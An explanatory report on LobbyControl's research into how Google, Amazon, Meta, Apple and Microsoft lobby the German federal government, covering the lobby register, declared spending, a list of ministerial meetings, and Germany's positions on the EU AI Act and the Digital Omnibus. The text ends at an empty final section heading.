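# LobbyControl's research on Big Tech lobbying in Berlin and German digital policy

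## LobbyControl and the disclosure of lobbying in Berlin

LobbyControl is a German non-profit association that investigates lobbying and campaigns for limits on it. Part of its research examines how Big Tech companies and their trade associations lobby the federal government in Berlin. Big Tech here means Google (Alphabet), Amazon, Meta, Apple and Microsoft. LobbyControl argues that the industry has outsized access to ministers and officials, and that German positions on AI, data protection and data centres repeat the industry's demands. Industry and government respond that lawmakers need to hear from the companies they regulate. Much of the evidence comes from the public lobby register, where those who lobby the Bundestag (the federal parliament) or the federal government must disclose their clients, spending, staff and the laws they seek to influence. The register has existed only since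 2022, and its gaps limit what anyone can prove with it.

### The organisation

Heidi Bank and others founded LobbyControl in 2005, in a twelve-square-metre office in Cologne. It is still based there and has a second office in Berlin. It had a record 8,590 members at the end of 2025, according to its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025/2026* (2026).

For years, a lobby register was one of LobbyControl's main causes. In 2017 it published a model law, the *Lobby-Transparenzgesetz*, with abgeordnetenwatch, a group that monitors members of parliament. Their draft would have let the public see who tries to influence legislation, on whose behalf and with what budget. The Bundestag passed a register law in 2021, after what Plehwe's *Mehr Transparenz wagen* describes as a long campaign by LobbyControl involving many academics.

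Felix Duffy and Helena Haack work on Big Tech at LobbyControl. Haack joined recently as a campaigner, and her work includes researching the companies' influence in Germany. LobbyControl works on Brussels lobbying with Corporate Europe Observatory, a research and campaign group based there, and the two jointly publish figures on how much the digital industry spends on lobbying the EU. LobbyControl researched the German energy law for data centres with the campaign organisation Campact, with support from the Umweltinstitut München, an environmental group.

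LobbyControl took in €2.243 million in 2025 and spent €2.362 million, covering the gap from reserves. About 84% of its income came from private donations and membership dues. Two foundation grants supplied a little over 10%: €160,000 from the Schöpflin Stiftung and €70,000 from Olin gGmbH, a charitable company. LobbyControl accepts no donations from businesses and caps each donor's contribution at 10% of its annual budget.

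So there is no sign that a rival of Google or Amazon pays for the research. But LobbyControl has policy aims of its own. Its petition *Jetzt Appell unterschreiben* (2025) calls on the EU's competition commissioner to force Google to sell off parts of its business. In its accounts, 58% of spending goes to "campaigns", a heading that covers research and publications as well as public actions and guided city tours.

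LobbyControl is also in the lobby register. Its entry, the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), shows lobbying costs of €410,001 to €420,000 for 2025, 2.82 full-time-equivalent staff, and seven people who lobby directly, including Duffy and Haack. One of its eleven listed projects is to get the government to enforce the EU's platform laws and strengthen competition law. LobbyControl is a party to the dispute, and it chose what to count and compare. That doesn't make its figures wrong, and anyone can check those that come from public records.

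### Where a lobbyist can act

Most German bills start in a ministry. A specialist unit (*Referat*) writes the ministry draft, the first full text of the bill. Other ministries comment on it, and the lead ministry then consults the federal states and interested associations under section 47 of the ministries' joint rules of procedure. The cabinet adopts the bill and sends it first to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, for comment, and then to the Bundestag. There a committee examines it, often holds a public hearing and proposes amendments before the full chamber votes. The Bundesrat then considers the bill again, and the federal president signs the law.

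A lobbyist can try to act at each of these points. The earliest are probably the most valuable, because a sentence is easier to change before several ministries have agreed on it. The formal consultation is open to many more groups, but it can be very short, and short deadlines favour those that already employ specialists. Mehr Demokratie, an association that campaigns for direct democracy, wants the consultation to last at least 20 working days, so that groups with little money can read a bill and comment properly. Its *Empfehlungen zur Verbesserung der Gesetzgebungsverfahren* (2025) also propose that members table amendments at least two weeks before the committee's final vote.

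The European Commission proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, negotiate and adopt them. In Berlin, one ministry leads on each proposal and agrees a German position with the other ministries concerned. The government then instructs its diplomats in Brussels, who negotiate in working groups long before ministers vote. If the ministries cannot agree, Germany usually abstains. Most digital laws need a qualified majority in the Council (55% of the member states, with 65% of the EU's population), so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

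Germany has almost a fifth of the EU's population, so its vote carries a lot of weight in the Council of the EU. LobbyControl says this is why Berlin matters so much to technology companies, as the federal government can advance, delay or block an EU proposal. The public also sees less of this process than of a domestic bill, because the government does not normally publish its instructions to negotiators.

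### What the lobby register discloses

From 1972 to 2021 Germany had only a voluntary list of associations. The lobby register law took effect on 1 January 2022, and a reform tightened it on 1 March 2024. The rules below follow the Bundestag's *Konsolidierte Fassung des Lobbyregistergesetzes (LobbyRG)* (2024), which includes amendments up to June 2024.

The law defines lobbying broadly, as any contact that aims to influence, directly or indirectly, how the Bundestag or the federal government reaches its decisions. Individuals and organisations must register if they lobby regularly or intend to keep doing it, lobby for others as a business, or pay someone else to lobby for them. They must also register if they make more than 30 different contacts within three months, a threshold that was 50 before the reform. The law covers contacts with members of the Bundestag, their groups and their staff,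 and with government officials from the chancellor down to heads of unit.

Many groups and activities are exempt from registration. Churches, political parties and party-affiliated foundations need not register, nor do employers' associations and trade unions when they deal with working conditions. Two narrower exceptions matter more for technology policy. A company need not register for answering a ministry's direct request for information, data or expertise, or for work on an expert body that the government has set up. These exceptions cover only those activities, so a company with a permanent lobbying office in Berlin cannot use them to avoid registering, but some of its contacts may be exempt from reporting.

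Registrants report their yearly lobbying spending in bands of €10,000. The figure covers the last completed financial year, and registrants have six months after that year ends to update it, so an entry in spring 2026 could still show spending for 2024. *Finanzielle Angaben zum Lobbyregister*, a small registrant's cost sheet, lists the official handbook's headings for the costs that count: wages and related costs; infrastructure, such as rent, IT and company cars; and representation, such as events, travel and public campaigns. Registrants estimate staff numbers in full-time equivalents, leaving out anyone who spends less than 10% of their working time on lobbying.

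This leaves room for judgement. A registrant whose Berlin office handles press work, sales to public authorities and lobbying has to decide how much of the rent to assign to each. The Bundestag administration can demand evidence if an entry looks plainly wrong or someone supplies a concrete tip, but registrants alone are responsible for their entries. The fine for a false entry can be up to €50,000 if it was deliberate and up to €20,000 if it was negligent. These fines are small compared with the budgets of the biggest registrants, which reach €15 million a year.

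Adding a lobbying agency's fees to its client's total may also count the same money twice. Agencies report what each client paid them, in bands of €50,000. The association of political consultants, degepol, objected to this disclosure on the ground that the client's own spending figure already includes the fees. Spending on lobbying in Brussels belongs in the German register only if the lobbying is aimed at the Bundestag or the German government.

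### What the 2024 reform added

Until a reform took effect in 2024, an entry in the lobby register showed mainly who was lobbying and with what resources, and registrants could legally refuse to give financial details. Just before the reform, 1,007 registrants, about 16%, were refusing, according to the register office's first official report, *Bericht der registerführenden Stelle nach § 9 Absatz 1 des Lobbyregistergesetzes* (Heyer, Meyer zu Heringdorf and colleagues, 2025). The reform ended the option to refuse. According to the Bundestag's record, the Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats, then governing together, voted for the reform in committee, and the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and the far-right AfD voted against it.

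The bigger change was to what registrants must disclose. They must now name each German or EU legislative project on which they lobby the Bundestag or the government. By the end of the quarter, they must also upload the main written statements and expert opinions they submitted on each project, with the date and the recipient ministry or parliamentary body. LobbyControl's own entry, for example, includes a ten-page paper on disclosure rules that it sent to the Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation on 9 February 2026, which anyone can download. LobbyControl uses these uploads for text comparison, in which it sets a draft law beside earlier lobby papers and marks where they agree.

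The archive grew quickly and held 7,358 papers from active registrants on 1 January 2025. Papers stay public for eight years after they leave a current entry. Only 1,413 of 5,973 active registrants had uploaded anything, while about half had named a project. Those who uploaded nothing did not necessarily break the rules. The duty covers only fundamental written statements, not spoken lobbying, and registrants need not upload papers that ministries or the Bundestag publish in a formal consultation.

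### What stays out of sight

The register's largest gap is individual meetings. Allianz Rechtssicherheit's *Handreichung Lobbyregister 2024* (2024) explains to charities that have to register that the register was never meant to document every communication. An entry can show that a company lobbied on a particular bill and sent a paper to a particular ministry, but not who met whom, how often, or what they discussed. LobbyControl wants the government to publish lobby meetings of ministers, parliamentary state secretaries and senior political officials, as the European Commission does. For now, counts of meetings have to come from other sources, such as government answers to questions from members of the Bundestag.

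The law also does not cover contacts below head of unit, although desk officers at that level do much of the drafting. The 2021 coalition agreement had promised to include these contacts. When the reform bill left them out, LobbyControl called this a clear breach of the agreement, and it was still demanding their inclusion in its register entry in July 2026. It judged the reform as a whole more favourably. The same entry describes the law as much improved, and LobbyControl's *Lobbyreport 2024* (2024) criticises the coalition for partly falling short of its own ambitions.

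A separate government rule is meant to fill some of the gap. The Bundesregierung's *Änderung der Gemeinsamen Geschäftsordnung der Bundesministerien (GGO)* (2024) introduced an "executive footprint", which since June 2024 has required the explanatory notes to a government bill to state the extent of any substantial contribution by lobbyists to its content. Ministries rarely give such details. In counts cited by a Bundestag paper, Transparency Deutschland, the German branch of the anti-corruption organisation, found the footprint mentioned in 30 of 120 bills, and LobbyControl found information about lobbyists' influence in 13 of 91 bills from the present government.

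It is hard to say how much of this is concealment. The word "substantially" lets a ministry decide that an association's suggestion was too minor to mention, and an outsider cannot tell whether that happened or nobody made a suggestion. Lange, Siever and Loeckel (2026), in *Zusammenstellung “Exekutiver Fußabdruck”*, collected the better examples for the digital ministry on behalf of LobbyControl, abgeordnetenwatch and Transparency Deutschland. None met all their requirements. They want a statute to replace the internal rule and to drop the threshold or at least reform it.

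### Two views of lobbying

LobbyControl itself lobbies and does not object to lobbying as such, but it disputes the idea that competing interests roughly balance each other out. In a statement for a hearing in a state parliament, it argued that power is unequal from the start because companies, business associations and the think tanks close to them have clearly more money and staff. Weaker interests therefore easily lose out, and one-sided access and covert methods make matters worse. LobbyControl wants limits on lobbying as well as disclosure, but concedes that neither would remove the underlying imbalance. Its February 2026 analysis of the register found that more than four-fifths of the largest lobby actors come from business. This supports the claim about unequal resources, but the register cannot show whether those resources influence decisions.

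The official case for consulting interest groups is that lawmakers need their expertise. Heyer and colleagues write that without it, neither ministries nor members of the Bundestag can survey the effects and unwanted side effects of increasingly complex rules. They base lobbying on the freedoms of speech and association and the right of petition, and they expect it to lead to better laws. They also accept that imbalances exist and that transparency alone will not remove them, so on this point the two sides are closer than their public quarrels suggest. degepol argues that membership fees do not necessarily indicate influence.

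The present government and the industry associations also argue that German firms carry too many rules to compete with American and Chinese rivals, and that simpler law would help domestic companies as much as foreign ones. In a draft report for a cabinet meeting on 15 July 2026, the Bundesregierung (2026) put the savings from its programme of cutting red tape at about €9.8 billion a year, and listed a law on the EU's energy efficiency directive among the recent measures. LobbyControl replies that large companies use the economic crisis to get rid of rules that protect everyone else. But a minister who already wants fewer rules may welcome an industry paper that proposes deleting one, even if the industry has no special access, and the resulting bill would look much the same.

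## What tech companies spend in Berlin and whom they reach

LobbyControl bases its claim that Big Tech has outsized access to the federal government on the spending companies declare in the lobby register and on how often they meet ministers and senior officials. The register shows that business as a whole has far more money for lobbying than other interests do. But it supports a weaker conclusion about Big Tech, because the five companies' declared spending in Berlin is close to that of a single German industry such as chemicals. The companies have wide access to the government, but the published list of meetings covers only tech companies, so it can't show whether others have less.

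### Business in the lobby register

In February 2026, LobbyControl found that over four-fifths of the largest lobby actors come from business. This finding covers only the top of the lobby register. Xpert.Digital, a German industry blog, attributes to LobbyControl a ratio of 81 to 7 between business and all other interest groups. Those numbers would fit a ranking of the 100 largest actors in which 12 belong to neither category. Given the register's reporting delay, the ranking is probably based mostly on 2024 spending. LobbyControl concluded that the business lobby's dominance is still growing and that public-interest organisations are increasingly important as a counterweight.

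A list of the largest lobby actors is skewed towards those with money. According to Xpert.Digital, only about half of all registrants name the economy as a field of interest, and that half could include consumer groups. Spending is also very uneven. Nearly 6,000 registrants declared a total of almost €900 million for 2024, and 164 of them spent more than €1 million each. The real total is probably higher because of the exemptions from registration.

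LobbyControl's *EU-Lobbyreport 2024*, which is about Brussels, argues that money makes an enormous difference in lobbying. It also describes much corporate lobbying as defensive. For instance, the chemical industry fought the EU's chemicals regulation, and German car makers fought limits on CO2 emissions. If that is right, some of the most successful lobbying is hard to detect because it keeps a rule from being adopted.

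### What the five companies spend

The five Big Tech companies spent €8.8 million on lobbying in Berlin in 2024 according to Xpert.Digital, and "over 7 million euros" according to ayedo, both company blogs. Neither figure is official. The register has no category for Big Tech, so getting a total means adding up the companies' own entries.

The two totals may well differ because the blogs used different versions of the Lobbyregister entries or included different subsidiaries. Meta, for example, which is registered as Facebook Germany GmbH, made its yearly update on 29 June 2026. In spring 2026, its entry still had the update of 26 June 2025, so totals compiled before and after the 2026 update would use different financial years for Meta. The register's €10,000 spending bands can't explain the gap, because they leave at most €50,000 of uncertainty across five entries, while the totals could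 be as much as €1.8 million apart.

A cautious estimate of the five companies' total lobbying spending in 2024 is €7 million to €9 million. That is at most about 1% of what all registrants declared, but the companies averaged €1.4 million to €1.8 million each, roughly ten times the average for all registrants. Together they spent about twenty times what LobbyControl declares for its own lobbying.

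The register gives little reason to think that Big Tech outspends Germany's established industries in Berlin, which spend on a similar scale or more. *Dauerbeschallung in Überzahl* (Eberhardt 2026), a study for the campaign group Finanzwende, puts spending by the insurers' lobby at over €15 million, the car makers' at €9.9 million and the chemical industry's at about €9.2 million. The digital industry spends €151 million a year in Brussels, but that figure covers many more companies than these five.

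The technology sector's big spenders also include companies from outside the US. Google and the German software group SAP were the top two IT companies in LobbyControl's first ranking, drawn up a year after the register began, according to the technology website Basic Tutorials.

### Who lobbies for a tech company

Large tech companies lobby in Berlin through their own offices, through trade associations and often through hired agencies, and each is useful for something different. A company's own spending therefore covers only part of the lobbying it pays for.

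The company's own staff deal with matters that affect its products directly. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Treffen der Bundesregierung mit außereuropäischen Tech-Unternehmen* (2026) lists meetings that give some idea of their work. Google's head of government affairs for the German-speaking countries talked to the labour ministry about AI and training, and to the justice ministry about regulating digital technologies. Local lobbyists often accompany senior executives visiting from abroad. Microsoft's president of global affairs took the company's head of legal and external affairs in Germany along to the foreign office and the interior ministry.

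Bitkom, Germany's largest digital industry association, represents the whole sector. Its members include German firms and the German subsidiaries of US companies, which makes it valuable to both. A ministry that would be wary of a request from Google may more readily accept the same request from an association of German employers and start-ups. Bitkom also has to take positions its members can accept, so a single company can't dictate them.

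Companies also join many other associations. Microsoft has 50 memberships and Google 28, according to ayedo's reading of the register. ayedo concludes that Big Tech is represented, directly or indirectly, almost everywhere AI, cloud computing or data protection is discussed in Berlin. That is plausible, but some members sit on an association's board while others may only receive its newsletter. Companies and associations sometimes work together more closely, as in June 2025, when Google and the retail federation HDE co-hosted an evening for parliamentarians. Thomas Jarzombek, a parliamentary state secretary at the digital ministry, attended.

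Companies can also meet a party's politicians through business groups close to the party, in a less formal setting than a ministry's consultation. One such group, the Wirtschaftsforum der SPD, carries the name of the Social Democrats, who are in the governing coalition, but it is separate from the party and listed in the Lobbyregister as a business association.

Agencies sell contacts, advice and staff time. EUTOP, which has been in this business since 1990, lobbies only on behalf of others. According to its entry in the Lobbyregister, it also commissions third parties to lobby. A client's message may therefore pass through two firms before it reaches an official.

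This makes it hard to put a single number on what a company spends on lobbying. Suppose a company pays an association €100,000 a year, and the association spends half its income on lobbying. About €50,000 of the company's money then appears in the association's entry, and a total built only from company entries leaves it out. If the company also reports part of the fee as its own lobbying cost, adding the two entries counts that part twice. Adding the association's whole budget to the Big Tech total would overstate it even more, since much of that money comes from German members. The blogs' totals are sums for five named companies, so they most likely leave out the lobbying those companies fund through Bitkom.

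### Football sponsorship

LobbyControl also counts some marketing as lobbying. Google is an official partner of the German men's national football team in 2026, a World Cup year, and Germany's top women's league has carried the name of Google's Pixel phones since the 2023/24 season. LobbyControl argues that such sponsorship is not harmless, because it creates closeness and social acceptance, and that Big Tech increasingly uses it as a lobbying method. It compares Google to Bayer, Signal Iduna and Allianz, which have put their names on stadiums.

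Counting football sponsorship as lobbying stretches the word well beyond the register law's definition. Naming a league after a phone mainly advertises the phone. LobbyControl may be right that a popular company gets a friendlier hearing, but it offers no example of a decision that the football money affected. It has a stronger case with company events that ministers attend. Wolfram Weimer, the federal government's commissioner for culture, went to a reception held by Amazon's film business in February 2026, while his office was dealing with streaming companies.

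### A year of meetings

The fullest official evidence on access comes from a question by the opposition Greens. They asked the government how often it had met eleven tech companies from outside Europe since taking office on 6 May 2025: Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Palantir and X. The Greens did not ask what was discussed, and they pointed out that the coalition had promised to make Germany digitally sovereign, meaning less dependent on foreign technology.

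The government answered on 19 May 2026. The main list, which covers the chancellor, ministers, ministers of state and state secretaries, has 57 entries for the first year, or about one a week. Separate lists record 13 attendances at company events and five government events in which the companies took part. The digital ministry accounts for 21 of the 57, followed by Weimer's office with seven and the economics ministry with six. The chancellery has four. The table breaks down the main list by company. Its first column adds up to more than 57 because some meetings included several companies.

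| Company | Entries in the main list | With the chancellor or a federal minister | Ministries and offices reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 16 | 7 | 10 |
| Microsoft | 15 | 1 | 8 |
| Amazon | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Apple | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| NVIDIA | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| TikTok | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Oracle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Palantir, X | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At least one of the five Big Tech companies took part in 46 of the 57 meetings. Google had the broadest access, with contacts in ten ministries and offices. Microsoft met almost exclusively with state secretaries. Three-quarters of OpenAI's meetings were with a minister or the chancellor, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, took part in most of them. Chancellor Friedrich Merz met the heads of Apple, NVIDIA and OpenAI, and Google's chief business officer. Two of the four companies, OpenAI and Google, had requested their meetings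 with him.

The figure of 57 is a better guide to how many parts of the government a company can reach than to how many separate approaches it made. Microsoft's president of global affairs had meetings with the foreign office and the interior, defence and economics ministries on 6 May 2026, and that one day in Berlin produced four entries. The opening of Google's AI centre in March 2026 produced another four in the list of company events. Some entries are hardly lobbying. Two ministers stopped at trade-fair stands, and two others sat on public panels with someone from Amazon.

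But the list leaves a lot out. The government does not have to record all its contacts, including phone calls and electronic messages, and it warned that its data might be incomplete. It keeps no minutes. In 15 of the 57 entries, the stated occasion is only a "general" or "bilateral" exchange. The Greens had also asked about heads of department at the digital ministry, the level just below state secretary, but the government declined to list any of their meetings, saying that contacts below the top level had been numerous and that it could not compile them. This is probably the most important omission, because much of the work on a bill happens at that level. The question did not cover associations, so a meeting with Bitkom would appear only if one of the eleven companies also took part.

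*OpenAI-Chef Altman trifft Regierung* (Schöneberg 2026), a later article in the daily *taz*, reported more than 100 meetings between tech companies and the government, and 18 held by the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, in half a year. The first figure is compatible with the government's answer, since its three lists have 75 entries in total and another five months had passed. The second is harder to reconcile with the answer, which lists 11 talks and three company events for Wildberger in a full year. The 18 must therefore cover a different period, more companies or the rest of the ministry's leadership.

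### Access, influence and the government's own aims

None of these figures shows that the companies got what they wanted. A company may spend more because it is losing, for example when a new law threatens its business. LobbyControl replies that companies would not keep paying for something that doesn't work. Its *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) argues that lobbying is worth the money, and links the growth in Big Tech's budgets to the pressure on digital rights. This is a reasonable argument about why companies lobby, but it doesn't show which rule changed because of the money. LobbyControl's text comparisons are a better answer because they examine the demands themselves.

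Bitkom's mixed membership is a more awkward problem for LobbyControl. German software firms, banks and manufacturers also complain about data protection rules, and an association that passes on their complaints is not just a front for Google. LobbyControl replies that weak rules on data and AI mainly strengthen already dominant companies and so deepen Germany's dependence on them. It similarly argues that the energy law for data centres favours US companies at the expense of smaller ones. The dispute is then about who benefits from a given rule, and the answer could differ from one rule to the next.

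The government also meets these companies because it wants their investment. Merz's meeting with NVIDIA was about investment in Germany and the EU, and the economics minister, Katherina Reiche, invited Amazon to an investors' event in Davos. The finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, joined Google at a press conference on its investments in Germany. In October 2026 the government held a summit for foreign investors where American tech companies announced projects worth billions. The state is also a customer. Eight of the 57 entries mention digital sovereignty or "sovereign" cloud services, so the government was talking to sellers of US technology about how to depend less on it.

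Critics see that as part of the problem. The campaign group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie argues in *Merz rollt Amazon und NVIDIA den roten Teppich aus* (2026) that the government has largely given up on sovereignty and presents any investment as a success. Duffy and Bram Vranken go further in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (2026), arguing that Wildberger's actions mainly served OpenAI's interests. But Wildberger may have wanted looser rules anyway. The list of meetings fits both accounts, since it doesn't show what either side asked for.

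It also has no comparison group. In the *taz* report *Lobbyismus bei der Bundesregierung* (November 2026), Laborenz counted at least 35 meetings between the government and Deutsche Bank, more than twice Google's total in the May list, though the two counts may cover different periods. This suggests that very large companies get frequent access whatever their industry. LobbyControl could accept that, since it makes the same complaint about business lobbying in general. To show that Big Tech crowds out other voices on digital policy, it would need the same list for small German cloud providers, trade unions and data protection groups.

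## Tech lobbying and Germany's positions on EU rules for AI and data

The Digital Omnibus is a set of European Commission proposals from November 2025 to amend the AI Act, the GDPR and other digital laws. LobbyControl's two studies of it show that Big Tech had asked for much of what the Commission proposed, but not that this was why Germany supported the changes. German companies wanted many of the same things, and the governing coalition had announced a rethink of data protection before the meetings that LobbyControl criticises. The best-known company lobbying Berlin in the 2023 dispute over the AI Act was German.

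### The 2023 dispute over foundation models

The AI Act began as a law about uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the European Parliament added duties for developers of foundation models, as general-purpose AI models were then usually called. In November 2023, near the end of negotiations, Germany, France and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for these models. The paper proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead, with developers following codes of conduct and publishing a "model card" that describes each model's abilities and limits. Violations would initially carry no fines.

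Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg start-up that trained its own language models, had the most at stake of any German company. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, argued publicly for regulating uses of AI but not the underlying technology. That same month, the company announced a funding round of about $500 million, with Bosch and SAP among the investors. The KI Bundesverband, an association of German AI companies, and Bitkom also warned against strict rules for models.

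US companies wanted light rules too, but the published evidence on their lobbying comes mostly from Brussels. Corporate Europe Observatory described in early 2023 how Google and Microsoft tried to shift duties from the developers of models to the businesses that use them. *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied Commission officials to soften the Act. LobbyControl seems to have published little original research on Germany's position. Corporate Europe Observatory argued in 2024 that Aleph Alpha and its French counterpart Mistral had served as Trojan horses for Big Tech. US companies stood to gain from the three governments' proposal, since they made most of the largest models. But even without American lobbying, Berlin had a reason to protect one of Germany's few model developers.

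The final Act did not adopt Germany's position. It requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act kept codes of practice as a way for developers to show that they comply.

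### The January 2026 comparison

The Digital Omnibus reopened the AI Act before much of it had taken effect. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compares eight of the Commission's changes, five on data protection and three on the AI Act, with earlier demands from companies and their associations. According to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026), seven of the eight closely match industry positions. The exception is presumably the looser rule on automated decisions, such as credit scoring, because Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl attribute that change mainly to insurers.

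In one of the AI Act examples, the Commission proposed deleting Article 49(2), which requires providers to register certain exempted systems in a public EU database. The Act lists uses that count as high-risk, among them biometric recognition, critical infrastructure and the selection of job applicants. A provider whose system is on the list can still conclude that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a minor preparatory task, and most of the strict duties then no longer apply. Because the provider must register the system, a journalist or a rejected applicant could find it in the database and question the exemption.

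The Commission's text gave Dot Europe, an association of internet companies with Big Tech members, what it had asked for. Dot Europe wanted providers to be exempt from registering a system if they had "concrete justifications" that it posed no significant risk. DigitalEurope, the industry's European umbrella association, got only part of what it wanted, because it had asked the Commission to abolish mandatory registration and the databases altogether. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl write that the deletion would remove any possibility of public oversight. That is slightly too strong, since providers would still have to document their assessment and show it to the authorities on request, though the public would no longer learn that a provider had exempted itself.

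In May 2026 the Parliament and the Council agreed on the AI part of the Omnibus. They rejected the Commission's proposal and restored the registration duty, according to *KI-Lobbying im transatlantischen Vergleich*, a policy paper by von Eynern and Schnock for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Social Democrats.

The industry did better on timing. The Commission had proposed postponing the high-risk rules by almost a year and a half, and the May agreement kept a delay. DigitalEurope and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby group for US tech companies, had both asked for at least 12 months' grace after technical standards or guidance became available. Meta wanted a pause and asked for one in Berlin as well, as its entry in the Bundestag's lobby register (2026) shows. Germany and France jointly called for a twelve-month delay on 18 November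 2025, the day before the Commission published its proposal. The German government and Big Tech agreed on this demand, but there was also a practical reason for a delay, since the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late.

The January comparison is mostly about Brussels, and only two of its eight examples cite lobbying in Germany. In one, Microsoft's German subsidiary argued for a narrower definition of personal data, and in the other, Google sent the federal government a paper dated 16 August 2025.

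### Google's paper and the German paper

Google's paper is the study's best evidence on Berlin. It proposes new wording for a specific article of the GDPR and predates the German government's own paper on the GDPR by almost ten weeks.

The GDPR lets anyone ask a company for a copy of the data it holds on them. Under Article 12(5), the company can charge a fee or refuse if a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. Google wanted this rule to also cover requests that would take a disproportionate effort to answer, given the scale of the data processing and the cost. The Commission instead added requests from people who abuse the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data".

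These tests would affect different people. Uber drivers have used access requests to get their work data after an algorithm dismissed them. Under the Commission's wording, a company could call that an abuse even if the request took little effort to answer. Someone with an ordinary privacy concern would pass the Commission's test but could fail Google's if their data was spread across thousands of systems.

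The German government had also complained about potentially abusive requests, according to heise's *Data Protection*, so the Commission's text is closer to Berlin's position than to Google's on this point. German employers have long objected that dismissed staff use access requests as leverage in severance talks, which would explain the abuse test even without lobbying by Google. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl write that Big Tech companies pushed these proposals. Google did try to weaken the same article, but the wording their study quotes from Google's paper differs from the Commission's.

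The rest of the German paper, dated 23 October 2025, also gives a mixed picture. Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Germany sets out two-stage plan to simplify EU’s data protection law* that the government wanted targeted changes through the Omnibus first and a broader discussion of data protection reform later. The government also complained that the Commission's existing plans "do not go far enough", according to PPC Land's *Germany pushes for sweeping data protection simplification beyond EU proposal*. These positions suited Big Tech, but the interior ministry also wanted to oblige manufacturers and suppliers to comply with European data protection law, heise reported. At present the main responsibility lies with whoever uses a product to process data, such as a school that runs Microsoft's office software. The new duty would have moved some of that responsibility to companies like Microsoft,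 which suggests that the government was not simply passing on Big Tech's wishes.

The German paper seems to have influenced the Commission's draft. noyb, the data protection group led by the Austrian activist Max Schrems, found that many changes in the draft looked like a one-to-one copy of German demands. But the paper is dated less than four weeks before the Commission's formal proposal, so some of the overlap may come from earlier exchanges between officials.

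### Altman's meetings with the government

In their October 2026 study, Duffy and Vranken focus on digital minister Karsten Wildberger and OpenAI head Sam Altman. In late September 2025, Wildberger gave a speech in Altman's honour at the Axel Springer Award, a prize from the German media group. He praised Altman's "incredible vision" and said that Germany wanted to give AI the training data it needs, while respecting authors and the integrity of knowledge. Duffy and Vranken interpret the speech as a promise of weaker data protection, and point out that the government presented its proposals only a month later.

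Altman met the chancellor or a minister five times in 2025. The table lists those meetings and the two papers in chronological order, with the purpose the government gave the Bundestag for each meeting.

| Date (2025) | Event | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 25 June | Altman meets Wildberger | General exchange |
| 16 August | Date of Google's paper to the government | Changes to the GDPR |
| 24 September | Altman meets Chancellor Friedrich Merz | Talk at the company's request |
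| 25 September | Altman meets Wildberger | Digital policy topics |
| 25 September | Altman meets Lars Klingbeil, the finance minister | General exchange |
| 22 October | Altman meets Wildberger | Digital policy topics (follow-up) |
| 23 October | Date of the German paper on the GDPR | Simplifying the GDPR |
| 19 November | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus | |

The last meeting took place the day before the date on the German paper. Despite the suspicious timing, it probably matters less than the September meetings because, with several ministries involved, the text was most likely almost finished by 22 October. The interior ministry also seems to have shaped at least part of the paper, and Altman had no recorded meeting there.

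On the day Altman met Merz, OpenAI and SAP announced "OpenAI for Germany", a joint offer for the public administration, according to osna.fm's *Sam Altman Meets German Government Five Times Amid Digital Sovereignty Concerns*. This project could explain several of the conversations, but the chancellery and the digital ministry will not disclose what the participants discussed. Rebecca Lenhard, a Green member of the Bundestag, conceded that meeting someone like Altman can be useful, but she wants Wildberger to explain why it happened so often. Her request seems reasonable because no other head of a foreign tech company had comparable access.

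Another meeting on the government's list, held on 18 December 2025, deserves at least as much attention. Wildberger talked to Google's chief business officer about "EU digital policy" and investment in Germany, a month after the Commission's proposal and six weeks before Germany sent the Council written comments on the GDPR changes. No other entry on the list includes EU digital policy as a named subject.

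### From the Cypriot to the Irish presidency

The Council's presidency changes every six months. The country that holds it chairs the working groups and writes the compromise texts, so it can steer negotiations. Cyprus held the presidency in the first half of 2026 and Ireland took over in July.

Under Cyprus's Council presidency, a group of member states tried to undo the parts of the proposal that critics most disliked. In March, Martin Ruby, Meta's chief lobbyist for the Nordic countries, emailed a Danish official to say he had heard that the Council was withdrawing some of the Commission's proposals, and asked for time to discuss it. Duffy and Vranken were the first to publish the email. They argue that the Council then changed course under Ireland's presidency, with the German government's support. In their account, it restored many of the disputed proposals, further weakened some of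 the remaining safeguards and adopted several of Big Tech's main messages.

The email shows that Meta was following the Council closely and was worried. But it was sent to Copenhagen, so it isn't evidence of lobbying in Berlin. Ireland also has reasons to be friendly to the industry, since Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple run much of their European business from there. In The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026), critics questioned whether Ireland could be an honest broker, shortly after Google had hosted a reception in Brussels to mark Ireland's presidency. But the presidency needed a qualified majority to adopt a position, so many governments besides Germany's must have accepted the text too.

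The Council's position of 21 October 2026 was also less one-sided than the study suggests. The Council wants to make it easier to train AI on personal data, which was a top priority for nearly every tech association. But it kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Commission had wanted to narrow that definition so that data with the names replaced by codes would often fall outside the law. DigitalEurope and Microsoft's German subsidiary had lobbied for such a change.

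### Where the law stands

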